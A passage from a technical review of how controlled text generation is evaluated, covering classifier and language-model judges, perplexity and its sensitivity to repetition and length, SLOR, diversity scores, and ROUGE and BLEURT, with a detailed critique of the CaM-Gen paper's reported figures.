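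Automatic and human evaluations of DExperts also found effects of very different sizes. By Perspective's scores, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% with GPT-2 to 12.8% with DExperts. Human raters who compared one continuation from each system judged the DExperts one less toxic only 10% more often than the GPT-2 one. The results are compatible because most individual GPT-2 continuations are harmless, so a random pair often shows no difference, whereas the automatic measure depends on the worst of 25. A large fall in a worst-case score may therefore be hard to notice in ordinary output.

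Chai and colleagues' study of search ads gives a more direct warning, because the gain measured with the classifier that had filtered their training data was twice the gain found by professional raters. When the evaluation classifier is separate from the one used in training, human raters often confirm the direction of a result. Feng and colleagues had six annotators rate 100 texts per model and task without knowing which model wrote them. For sentiment, their method, KEST, beat the best alternative by 1.7 points on F1, and the annotators also rated its texts clearly higher for relevance to the target (3.87 compared with 3.62). For topic, the F1 gain was 1.4 points, but the difference in human ratings was small and not statistically significant.

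### Lorandi and Belz's re-evaluation

Published control scores are hard to compare because each paper chooses its own prompts and classifier. Lorandi and Belz therefore ran 12 systems under the same conditions. Of the 44 papers they found on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, only 10 had usable public code and models. They dropped two of these because their topics didn't match the others, then added two older systems that many papers use for comparison and two prompted language models.

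The prompts came from four datasets: 35 short prompts from the PPLM paper, 5,000 neutral openings from web pages, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. Each system generated one text per prompt and target with each of three random seeds, or about 43,000 texts per system for sentiment. Three classifiers labeled each text for sentiment and three others for topic. For single attributes, the main score was the average of the three classifiers' accuracies.

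The choice of classifier changed the ranking. These are the sentiment scores for some of the systems, in percent:

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| LLaMa2 with a plain prompt | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

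GeDi scores highest when DistilBERT or T5 is the classifier, but well below Prior CTG when DeBERTa is. This is probably because DeBERTa tends to label positive texts negative, as it did with 27% of the positive reviews in real Yelp data. GeDi's results for negative targets were almost perfect, so DeBERTa probably labeled only about 62% of the texts GeDi generated for positive targets as positive.

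That classifier also came from the researchers who built Prior CTG. This doesn't prove that it favors their system, and their topic classifier ranked Prior CTG slightly below both PPLM and GeDi. But Prior CTG ranks first on sentiment only when their sentiment classifier is included. By majority vote among the three classifiers, GeDi scored 97.4% and Prior CTG 92.4%. Voting isn't neutral either, because DistilBERT and T5 were trained on the same movie-review dataset and can outvote DeBERTa.

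Accuracy on real text doesn't predict how closely classifiers will agree on generated text. The three topic classifiers were all 94% to 95% accurate on real news, but they scored PPLM at 68.6%, 65.9% and 81.9%.

The mix of targets also affects how PPLM's topic results compare with those of other systems. PPLM has no setting for world news, sports or business, so its scores must come from science and technology alone, the topic on which the systems generally did best. Comparing its average with that of a system that had to write on all four topics therefore favors PPLM.

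For six systems, the original papers had used one of the same sets of prompts, which gives eight pairs of scores:

| System and target | Prompts | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | PPLM | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | PPLM | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| BOLT, sentiment | PPLM | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM, sentiment | PPLM | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| DExperts, sentiment | Web pages | 95.4 | 50.5 |
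| DisCup, sentiment | Web pages | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Prior CTG, topic | PPLM | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | PPLM | 49.1 | 76.5 |

The correlation between the original and new scores is only 0.31. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published results may substantially misrepresent what systems can do.

The largest discrepancy, however, seems to come from the re-evaluation itself. DExperts multiplies GPT-2's probability for each token by a factor that depends on its two steering models:

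new probability ∝ p(token) · ( p₊(token) / p₋(token) )^α

Here p₊ comes from the model of the desired sentiment, p₋ comes from the model of the opposite sentiment, and α sets the strength of the steering. If p₊ is twice p₋, the factor is 9.2 at α = 3.2, the strength Liu and colleagues used for sentiment. At α = 0 the factor is always 1, which leaves GPT-2 unsteered. The settings that Lorandi and Belz list for DExperts include α = 0. Their score of 50.5% is also close to the 50.02% of positive continuations that Liu and colleagues found for unsteered GPT-2 on these neutral prompts. The score therefore almost certainly fell from 95.4 to 50.5 because the steering was off, so the fall is not evidence against the method.

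With only eight pairs, DExperts has a large effect, and excluding it raises the correlation between the original and new scores from 0.31 to 0.74. The original scores then seem to be a fair guide to which systems work better but an unreliable guide to how well each works, since five of the other seven pairs still differ by 8 to 27 points. Some of that difference is sampling error, because 35 prompts, two sentiments and three seeds give only 210 texts, with a margin of error of about 5 points for PPLM and 7 for BOLT.

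Another system, Multi CTG, probably had a similar fault. When asked for a sentiment and a topic together, it got the sentiment right 50.1% of the time, the topic 24.9% and both 12.5%. With two sentiments and four topics, a system that ignored its targets would score 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Comparing every score with such a baseline, as in the Webhose check, would have flagged both systems before publication.

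The two-attribute test also shows how averaging can hide failures. Prior CTG matched the requested sentiment in 85.5% of texts and the requested topic in 64.9%, an average of 75.2%. Many papers report such an average, but only 53.9% of the texts satisfied both requests. That share can't be calculated from the average or even from the two separate scores, which allow anything from 50.4% to 64.9%, depending on how often the two errors occur in the same text. The paper describes PPLM as the best system in this test, but in its table Prior CTG leads on both the average and the share of texts that satisfied both requests.

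Lorandi and Belz used no human raters, so their study can show that classifiers disagree but not which one is right.

### Language-model judges

Researchers now often ask a large language model to judge the output. A prompt can describe any attribute, so they don't need to collect labels and train a classifier for each one. The judge was also usually trained on different data than the classifier that steered the generator.

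One benefit of using a language model as the judge is that it can label a text as having no attribute. An ordinary classifier has to choose a class even for gibberish, and it may choose the same one every time. *The Illusion of Control* reports this fault in the standard classifier for its restaurant reviews. The study's language-model judge could label the collapsed texts as having no attribute, which is why they scored below random guessing.

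The result also depends on the judge's instructions. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify sentiment, topic and formality. It instructed the judge to classify even broken or repetitive text if an attribute was still recognizable, and to answer "none" only when nothing could be made out. Under this rule, a text that repeats "wonderful" fifty times counts as a success for positive sentiment, so the study had the judge rate fluency separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Control scores from this judge are not comparable with those from a judge that rejects broken text.

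Language-model judges also have biases of their own. Labroo and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 rank five texts in a single step and found that it too often ranked the first text lowest. They switched to comparing two texts at a time, in both orders:

score of text i against text j = ½ · [ J(i, j) + 1 − J(j, i) ]

J is 1 if the judge finds more of the attribute in the text it reads first, 0 if it finds more in the second and 0.5 for a tie. If the judge always chose the first text, both J values would be 1 and the score would be 0.5, a tie, so this position bias cancels out. A preference for longer texts would not cancel out, because the judge would choose the longer text in either order.

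Human labels can correct for other errors even when their cause is unknown. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of 10,000 generated texts. A person labels a random 200 of them and accepts 172, while the judge accepted 182 of the same texts. The judge's acceptance rate is 5 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 texts is 85%. The calculation has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with the judge's labels as the predictions and the human labels as the correction. If the person and the judge disagreed on only those ten texts, the margin of error is about 3 points, compared with 5 from the human labels alone. Because the sample comes from the generator's own output, the correction still works if the generator has learned to exploit the judge.

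This correction isn't available for an outcome metric, because a person reading a CaM-Gen article can't tell how many comments it would have received. A language-model judge can't reliably tell either. Even Claude Opus 5.5 often made mistakes on Upworthy's headline pairs, which are a much easier case.

### Graded targets and side effects

Control accuracy treats every miss alike. If the target is "high", an article that the classifier calls "medium" costs as much as one it calls "low". For ordered targets, a rank correlation such as the one Labroo and colleagues used is more informative. The formula is

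ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between a text's requested and measured rank and n is 5. One swap of neighbors gives 0.9 and a complete reversal gives −1. The average over their 75 prompts can hide a lot of variation. Llama's near-zero average for clarity in written arguments came with a standard deviation of 0.52, so the model got the order partly right for some prompts and partly backward for others.

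A generator can also score well on control accuracy while changing something the user wanted to keep, because the metric doesn't measure whether the text stays on topic or fits the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model fine-tuned only on positive movie reviews. On the prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the fine-tuned model produced positive continuations 43.8% of the time, compared with 36.4% for DExperts. But the fine-tuned model tended to turn every text toward movies. In the human comparisons, GeDi nearly matched DExperts at continuing positive prompts negatively, but its continuations fitted the prompts much less well.

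One remedy is to run a second classifier on an attribute that should stay the same. Hu and Li's bias score does this for the subject of a review. The penalty in *C3TG* does it for many attributes at once, but the system also uses that penalty to choose the next rewrite. Measuring its side effects would therefore require classifiers that the system doesn't use, as measuring control accuracy does.

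The obvious check for CaM-Gen would be to use a topic classifier to test whether articles drift from the requested subject when the target changes from "low" to "high". Goyal and colleagues compared word counts and parts of speech across the three targets, but not topics.

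## Perplexity as a measure of fluency

A text can hit its target and still be unreadable, so papers on controlled generation usually report a fluency score as well. The most common one is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If a model assigns the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, their product is 0.004 and the perplexity is 0.004 to the power −1/4, or about 3.98. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if four tokens were equally likely at every step. A repeated phrase is much easier to predict. If each of its tokens has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.11, close to the minimum of 1.

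### Testing a model or testing a text

Perplexity can evaluate a language model by measuring how well it predicts held-out human text. It can also evaluate generated text by measuring how well a separate model predicts that text. CaM-Gen reports the perplexity of generated text under a pretrained GPT-2.

The logarithm of perplexity has two parts. H is the entropy per token, which measures how varied the text is, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another:

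held-out text: log PPL = H(people) + KL(people ‖ model)

generated text: log PPL = H(generator) + KL(generator ‖ judge)

Held-out perplexity is measured on human writing, whose variety is fixed, so a model can lower it only by improving its predictions. But when a judge model scores generated text, the generator can lower its perplexity either by matching the judge's distribution more closely or by writing less varied text. A generator gets the lowest possible score by always producing the text to which the judge assigns the highest probability.

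Adding a second score for each text, such as the variety of its vocabulary, doesn't solve this. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that for any two scores computed on each text separately, a generator that only ever writes two texts can reach the best possible trade-off between the average scores. Repeating the same texts doesn't make either average worse.

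### Judge, length and averaging

A model tends to give better fluency scores to text generated by its own model family. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) compared its own system, which generates text with BERT, with PPLM, which uses GPT-2. On texts of 20 tokens, perplexity under GPT-2 XL was 61.1 for PPLM and 167.2 for the BERT-based system (lower is better). A similar score computed with BERT ranked the BERT-based system higher. One of the PPLM samples ends with "only the third the the the", and human raters found the BERT-based system's text more fluent in 62.9% of comparisons.

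CaM-Gen's GPT-2 versions have perplexities between 3 and 27, while its CVAEs, built from small recurrent networks, have perplexities between 21 and 73. The GPT-2 versions probably do write better, but measuring perplexity with GPT-2 is likely to exaggerate the gap.

Longer texts also have lower perplexity. PPLM's perplexity was 113.1 at 12 tokens, 61.1 at 20 and 29.0 at 50, although at 50 tokens raters preferred PPLM only slightly. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) shows why with two sentences about the emperor Nero, which have perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 together. If the first sentence's perplexity is unchanged, the second's must have dropped from 187.9 to about 40, because the scoring model now has the first sentence about Nero as context.

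Length should matter less for news articles, because Wang and colleagues found that perplexity is fairly stable above 100 tokens. It could matter a lot for CaM-Gen's CVAEs, which generate one sentence at a time, if the researchers scored those sentences separately.

Rare words and punctuation have large effects too. In one set of examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest perplexity, while a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest. When Wang and colleagues removed only the last punctuation mark from passages of good Wikipedia articles, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280.

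A few texts with very high perplexities can dominate those averages. If nine texts score 20 and one scores 5,000, the mean is 518, while the median is 20. Averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating gives 35. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, repeating the last token of every passage lowered the mean from 412 to 235, even though perplexity rose in 70% of the passages.

All this makes perplexities from different papers nearly impossible to compare. Hu and Li's GPT-2 models gave real Yelp reviews a perplexity of 32.4. Mireshghallah and colleagues report a median of 169.5 for handwritten sentences in the style of Yelp reviews.

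### Repetition

Repetition lowers perplexity more than any of these. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large both to continue web pages under different sampling settings and to measure the perplexity of the results. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| How the text was produced | Perplexity | Texts stuck in a loop |
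|---|---|---|
| Beam search (looks for the most probable text) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. Perplexity varied fifteenfold across decoding settings with the same model, and the text with the lowest perplexity was among the worst. Loops continue because each repetition makes the next one more probable. People tend not to state the obvious, so good writing is regularly a little surprising. Holtzman and colleagues therefore argue that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text, rather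 than the lowest possible.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by taking 2,786 Wikipedia passages and repeating the last ten tokens of each twelve more times. This ruined the passages, yet their average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.84, and no passage scored worse.

Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, studied the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, the model CaM-Gen started from. They measured surprise in bits per token, the base-2 logarithm of perplexity. Repetition of whole sentences largely disappeared above about 2.5 bits (a perplexity of 5.7). A sample at 1.9 bits (a perplexity of 3.7) contains three consecutive statements that someone was told the FBI had obtained information about the German secret police. In a test with 43 people, texts at 3 bits (a perplexity of 8) were rated higher for fluency, coherence and quality than texts at 2.5, 4 and 5 bits.

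### CaM-Gen's sudden drop

Goyal and colleagues treat lower perplexity as better. These are their figures for the GPT-2 versions:

| Outcome metric | Marker only | Insertions, trained with L_G | Metric loss added | Causal loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation (Webhose) | 16.27 | 15.14 | 3.03 | 3.19 |
| Replies (Webhose) | 17.76 | 13.94 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Comments (New York Times) | 27.45 | 23.59 | 14.99 | 13.18 |
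| Upvotes (New York Times) | 27.44 | 23.57 | 14.93 | 13.19 |

On Webhose, adding the metric loss cut perplexity by 75% to 80%. This is surprising, because the metric loss rewards predicted engagement and has no term for fluency. Goyal and colleagues argue that every version is meant to hit a target, and that a generator that hasn't learned how to do so produces noisy text. On their account, feedback from the metric loss helps the generator hit the target, which makes its text less noisy.

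Perplexity does not fall most where control improves most, which it would if that were right. On replies, the metric loss raised control accuracy by only 0.30 points, but perplexity fell from 13.94 to 3.48. Adding the causal loss raised control accuracy by another 8 points and barely changed perplexity. On participation, the causal loss added 7 points and perplexity rose slightly. On the *Times* data, the metric loss improved control nearly twice as much for upvotes as for comments, yet perplexity fell by almost the same amount for both. Perplexity seems to depend on the article collection and the kind of training, and hardly at all on how well the generator meets its target.

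Alternatively, the metric loss may have made the text repetitive or formulaic. Perplexities of 3.03 and 3.48 equal 1.6 and 1.8 bits per token, well inside the range where Basu and colleagues found repeated sentences. In the equation for generated text, KL can't be negative, so the generator's entropy can't exceed the logarithm of its perplexity. At a perplexity of 3.03, its text can be no more varied than a choice among three equally likely tokens at each step.

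Training could easily have caused this. The fastText classifier averages word vectors, so repeating a phrase typical of the target class isn't penalized and may even raise the score. L_G doesn't discourage repetition in generated articles either, because it is calculated only on real ones. And if the researchers used REINFORCE without a baseline, every article the generator wrote became more probable, which can narrow the range of what it writes over time.

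Formulaic writing could also produce a low score without any loops. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion language models, describes "template collapse", in which a model repeatedly writes the same article with different names and numbers. But a template is predictable only to a judge that has learned it, and GPT-2 came out in early 2019, before there was any coronavirus news to train on. Repetition within each article therefore seems the more likely cause of the low score on Webhose.

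The *Times* perplexities of 13 to 15 are less alarming, because they are far above the range where sentences repeat and close to the 12.38 that Holtzman and colleagues found for human web pages. Real text in the other studies had higher perplexity, with 18.0 for Hu and Li's biographies and 32.4 for their Yelp reviews, although these were short texts in other domains.

None of this proves that the generated Webhose articles were repetitive. The paper reports no diversity score, human rating or sampling settings. It also omits the perplexity of the real articles under the same judge, which would have been easy to calculate. If the real articles scored about 15, a score of 3 for the generated ones would clearly show that the generator had gone wrong.

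### Discounting rare words with SLOR

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, tries to remove the penalty for rare words. It subtracts how probable the words are by themselves from how probable they are in context:

SLOR = (1/N) · [ log p(text) − Σ log p(xᵢ) ]

where p(xᵢ) is the probability of a token without any context. Higher is better. Suppose a judge gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 after "She adopted a" and "ferret" a probability of 0.001, and that "dog" is also 100 times as common in general. Each word is then equally more probable in context than by itself, so the two sentences have the same SLOR. With four tokens each, the ferret sentence has more than three times the perplexity.

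Lorandi and Belz calculated both perplexity and SLOR in their comparison of control systems. Low perplexity and high SLOR are both good, so perfect agreement would give a correlation of −1. The correlation was −0.07 across all the sentiment systems, but −0.98 without the two prompted large models, Falcon and LLaMa2. The prompted models had average perplexities as high as 4,326 but ordinary SLOR scores. Lorandi and Belz suggest that the judge model assigned high perplexity to good but less common wording, and that SLOR corrected for this.

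Their own numbers point to a simpler cause. Adding SLOR to the logarithm of perplexity gives a measure of how rare a system's words are. This sum is between 15.5 and 16.3 for the seven other sentiment systems. Their words are similarly rare, so adjusting for rarity changes little and the scores agree. For Falcon with a plain instruction, the sum is 20.2, which would mean that its typical word was about 60 times rarer than theirs. This is implausible because Falcon was continuing the same prompts.

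More likely, a few strange outputs had enormous perplexities and inflated the mean. SLOR uses logarithms, so such outputs affect it far less, though reporting the median perplexity would have helped as much. If Falcon's words were about as common as those of the other systems, its SLOR would correspond to a perplexity of about 31 instead of the reported 1,911. Similarly, LLaMa2's perplexity rose from 47 with a plain instruction to 1,481 when the prompt included two examples, while its SLOR fell only from 12.93 to 12.63.

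SLOR also doesn't correct for repetition. In the topic test, CTRL had the best perplexity (17.87) and the best SLOR (14.98), but its output was the least varied. Only 4.2% of its two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 31.5% to 61.9% for the other systems.

### What to report alongside perplexity

That last measure is Distinct-n, the number of different n-token sequences divided by the total number. "The virus spread and the virus spread" has six two-word sequences, four of them different, so its Distinct-2 is 0.67. Calculating it for each article would reveal loops, and calculating it over all articles together would also reveal templates. The score falls as the amount of text grows, because common sequences recur, so a fair comparison needs equal amounts of text.

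Self-BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in each generated text also occur in the others, so a lower score means more variety. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, human text scored 0.31 and text made of the most probable tokens scored 0.50. Text sampled from all tokens scored 0.28, making it more varied than human writing by this measure, but it was often incoherent. Diversity scores are therefore useful for catching repetition, but the target should again be the human value.

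*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two kinds of score by dividing the square of Distinct-2 by the logarithm of perplexity. A varied text with a Distinct-2 of 0.9 and a perplexity of 20 gets 0.27, while a repetitive text with a Distinct-2 of 0.3 and a perplexity of 3 gets 0.08. But the formula fails for extremely repetitive text, because the logarithm approaches zero as perplexity approaches 1. A text with a Distinct-2 of 0.2 and a perplexity of 1.11 gets 0.38, the best score of the three. Reporting Distinct-2 and perplexity separately avoids this problem.

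Whether perplexity or Distinct-2 is more informative depends on how a model fails. *Steering Without Breaking* compared both with fluency ratings from a language-model judge. For three of its four diffusion models, lower perplexity went with higher fluency (correlations of −0.77 to −0.88). For the fourth, LLaDA, perplexity correlated only weakly with the ratings (+0.21), while Distinct-2 correlated strongly (0.93).

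Language-model judges are now a common way to check fluency, typically by rating each text 0, 1 or 2. The evidence that they agree with people is encouraging but limited. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) relies on an earlier test in which five people each rated 30 texts for fluency, relevance and the presence of a requested concept. The judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and the human raters correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but this agreement was only moderate, so such ratings are better for comparing averages over many texts than for assessing a single one. *MetaSteer* (2026) found agreement of about 0.70 between its judge and a single human rater on 50 texts.

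Human checks can also miss repetition. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), nine people made 300 usable comparisons between generators, but they saw only the first 35 words of each text, while the language-model judges received 1,024 tokens. An article can start repeating itself after that opening. Basu and colleagues found that under restrictive sampling settings, repetition increases as a text gets longer, so anyone checking the CaM-Gen articles for it would have to read them to the end.

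## ROUGE and BLEURT as measures of faithfulness

ROUGE and BLEURT measure how closely a generated text resembles a reference, which is usually a text that a person wrote. Calculating perplexity, by contrast, requires only the generated text and a judge model. Researchers often use ROUGE and BLEURT scores to check that a system wrote what it was supposed to, but this works only if the reference specifies what that was.

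### What a text can be faithful to

Suppose a newspaper asks a language model to rewrite a report on a council meeting so that it draws more comments. The original report is the source, and the rewrite should be faithful to its facts. If an editor has also rewritten the report, the editor's version can serve as a reference. Resemblance to the reference is good evidence that the model's rewrite is good, but a good rewrite can also use different words. If the original report got the vote wrong, all three versions may be false.

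CaM-Gen has no source text to be faithful to. It writes from a topic, some keywords and an engagement class, so it has to invent details such as how a council voted on closing a library. A researcher can compare its output with a real article that has the same keywords, but countless other articles would fit them too. If the real article reports that the library will close and the generated one reports that it will stay open, the generator has not failed at its task, but its article still loses points for every word that differs.

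A reference score also doesn't measure whether the invented events are true. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the system to write fake news and recommend adding a detection and review step before anyone deploys it.

### Counting shared words

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), introduced a family of scores for machine-written summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a text shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighboring words. Each count gives a recall and a precision:

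recall = shared items / items in the reference

precision = shared items / items in the generated text

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Lin defined both scores as recall alone, but many papers now report F1.

If the reference is "the council voted to close the library" and the generated sentence is "the library will close after the council vote", they share five words, counting "the" twice. Recall is 5/7 and precision is 5/8, so the ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.67. Reducing words to their stems first would make "voted" match "vote" and raise the score to 0.80. Of the six word pairs in the reference and the seven in the generated sentence, only "the council" and "the library" match, so the ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.31.

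ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Here that series is "the … close … the", which has three words, so ROUGE-L is 0.40. Lin's example shows why order matters. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2, because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.50.

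BLEU, an older score from machine translation, multiplies the precisions for runs of one to four words:

BLEU = brevity penalty · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 if the generated text is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the generated text. This keeps a system from scoring well by generating only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

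Now insert "not" before "to close" in the reference and score the result as if a model had written it.

| Generated sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the library will close after the council vote | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0 |
| the council voted not to close the library | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The second sentence reverses the council's decision but scores higher on every measure. The first has a BLEU score of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

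Such mistakes matter less in the setting ROUGE was built for. Lin compared each system's average score with people's ratings of how much of a human summary's content the system had covered. The summaries condensed the same news stories to a set length, such as 100 words, so they had to share many names and facts. The set length also prevented systems from raising their recall by writing more. When several references exist, Lin takes the highest score among them, which allows for some variety in wording, but no practical number of references would cover every article that could follow from ten keywords.

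### BERTScore and BLEURT

*BERTScore* (2019) replaces exact matches with similarities between word vectors from BERT, a pretrained transformer, so "voted" and "vote" count as nearly the same word. Precision is the average similarity between each token in the generated text and the closest token in the reference. Recall is calculated the same way, but matches each reference token to the closest token in the generated text.

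Opposites can also have similar vectors, because they occur in similar sentences. For example, "the meal was great" and "the meal was awful" have three words in common. If the similarity is 1 for each of those words and 0.8 for "great" and "awful", BERTScore is 0.95, even though the sentences have opposite meanings.

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained a model to predict the rating a person would give. BERT reads the reference and the generated sentence together and turns the pair into one vector v. A final layer converts the vector into a predicted rating:

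ŷ = W · v + b

Human ratings are expensive to collect, so BLEURT is first trained on pairs that each contain a Wikipedia passage and an altered version of it. About 6.5 million pairs were made from 1.8 million passages by blanking out words and having BERT fill the gaps, translating passages into another language and back, and deleting words at random.

BLEURT learned to predict several automatic signals for each pair of original and altered texts, including the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, how probable each version was as a back-translation of the other, and whether the original implied or contradicted the altered version according to another classifier. In the last stage, the researchers trained BLEURT on human ratings y of machine translations, minimizing the average of (y − ŷ)², where ŷ is BLEURT's predicted rating.

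To measure agreement with people, they used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.625 therefore means the same order for about 81% of pairs. These are the averages for translations into English, from two editions of an annual competition:

| Score | Tau, 2017 | Same order as people | Tau, 2019 | Same order as people |
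|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.324 | 66% | 0.227 | 61% |
| BERTScore (best version) | 0.580 | 79% | 0.320 | 66% |
| BLEURT | 0.625 | 81% | 0.338 | 67% |

*Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* (Sellam and Parikh, 2020) describes BLEURT as about 48% more accurate than BLEU on the 2019 data. That figure is based on the ratio of their tau values, and BLEURT orders 6 percentage points more pairs correctly. All the metrics did worse in 2019, partly because the human ratings were noisier.

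A learned score depends on the texts it was trained on. Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on poor translations and tested it on good ones, to imitate systems that improve over time. Without pre-training on Wikipedia, BLEURT soon did worse than BLEU as the gap in quality grew. With pre-training, it held up except in the most extreme test, which left only 11.9% of the training data. All the scores matched human ratings less closely when the translations were all good, because the translations differed less in quality. This makes the scores less reliable for judging current models, whose text is nearly always fluent.

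BLEURT adapted reasonably well to short descriptions of buildings, cities and artists. Without training on any ratings from that task, it was comparable to BERTScore. But each description had to express a given set of facts, and the references expressed the same facts.

Negation is another weak point. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) trained the smallest version of BLEURT further on negation, and its scores then correlated at 0.65 with those in the study's test set.

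### Why −0.8 has no plain meaning

The original BLEURT scores have no natural zero because the competition's organizers standardized the ratings, subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. A score of 0 therefore means a translation is of about average quality, and −1 means it is a standard deviation worse. Scores don't necessarily run from 0 for an unrelated sentence to 1 for an exact copy.

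BLEURT-20, a version from 2021, has a different scale. Its training data also included exact copies of references, as examples of perfect output, and random tokens, as examples of catastrophic output. According to Google Research, its scores run roughly from 0 for random output to 1 for a perfect match. A BLEURT score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

Google Research's documentation also notes that BLEURT does not cleanly separate meaning from fluency. Raters in the competition judged how well a translation expressed the meaning of the reference, but their ratings correlated closely with fluency, and the artificial errors in the training data made the two even harder to separate. A higher BLEURT score can therefore reflect a closer match in meaning or only more fluent English.

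### CaM-Gen's reference scores

Goyal and colleagues list ROUGE and BLEURT under fluency. As references they used real test articles with the same keywords and the same target. These are the scores for the GPT-2 versions on two of the four outcome metrics:

| Outcome metric | GPT-2 version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation (Webhose) | Marker only | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.002 | −0.98 |
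| | Insertions, trained with L_G | 0.110 | 0.013 | 0.085 | −0.81 |
| | Metric loss added | 0.113 | 0.012 | 0.074 | −0.83 |
| | Causal loss added | 0.201 | 0.022 | 0.130 | −0.79 |
| Comments (New York Times) | Marker only | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.135 | −0.83 |
| | Insertions, trained with L_G | 0.095 | 0.051 | 0.088 | −0.87 |
| | Metric loss added | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.052 | −0.89 |
| | Causal loss added | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.049 | −0.81 |

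The causal model's ROUGE-1 on participation is 0.201, twenty times the baseline's. Unless the researchers removed common words first, two articles of equal length on unrelated subjects would score about the same from "the", "of", "and", "to", "a" and "in" alone, because these six words make up nearly a fifth of ordinary English prose.

The baseline's score of 0.010 is harder to explain, because the word "the" alone should contribute about 0.06. The most likely causes are very short output or a scoring error. In either case, much of the rise would come from a problem with the baseline.

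Bad writing can also get a ROUGE-1 score at this level. A 500-word article that only repeated "the number of cases in the state rose" would score about 0.11 against a typical article of the same length, just by matching "the", "of" and "in".

The *Times* scores move the other way. On comments, ROUGE-1 falls moderately from the baseline to the causal model, while ROUGE-2 falls from 0.088 to 0.010 and ROUGE-L from 0.135 to 0.049. Upvotes show the same pattern. The baseline's ROUGE-L is almost as high as its ROUGE-1, so nearly all the words it shared with the references came in the same order, as they would in a shared passage but not if the overlap were scattered common words. The baseline may have reproduced stock phrases from the newspaper, or the program may have scored the prompt along with the article, which would add overlap because both texts have the same keywords. In either case, losing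 the overlap did no harm. But it's also possible that the baseline wrote better articles and the causal model lost something valuable. Only reading the articles could show which explanation is right.

BLEURT stays between −0.98 and −0.79 for every GPT-2 version on all four metrics. Its human ratings come from news, as CaM-Gen's articles do, but they are for translations that were all meant to express the reference's meaning. Two separate articles about school closures aren't meant to express the same meaning, so BLEURT may not suit CaM-Gen well.

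Length is another problem. *BLEURT Checkpoints*, Google's list of versions, gives limits of 128 or 512 tokens for the older ones. The limit covers both texts together, and the program cuts off the rest. CaM-Gen's training articles run to 5,000 words, so if Goyal and colleagues scored whole articles, BLEURT would often have scored only their openings. They don't say how they divided the text, which version of BLEURT they used, or whether their ROUGE scores are recall or F1.

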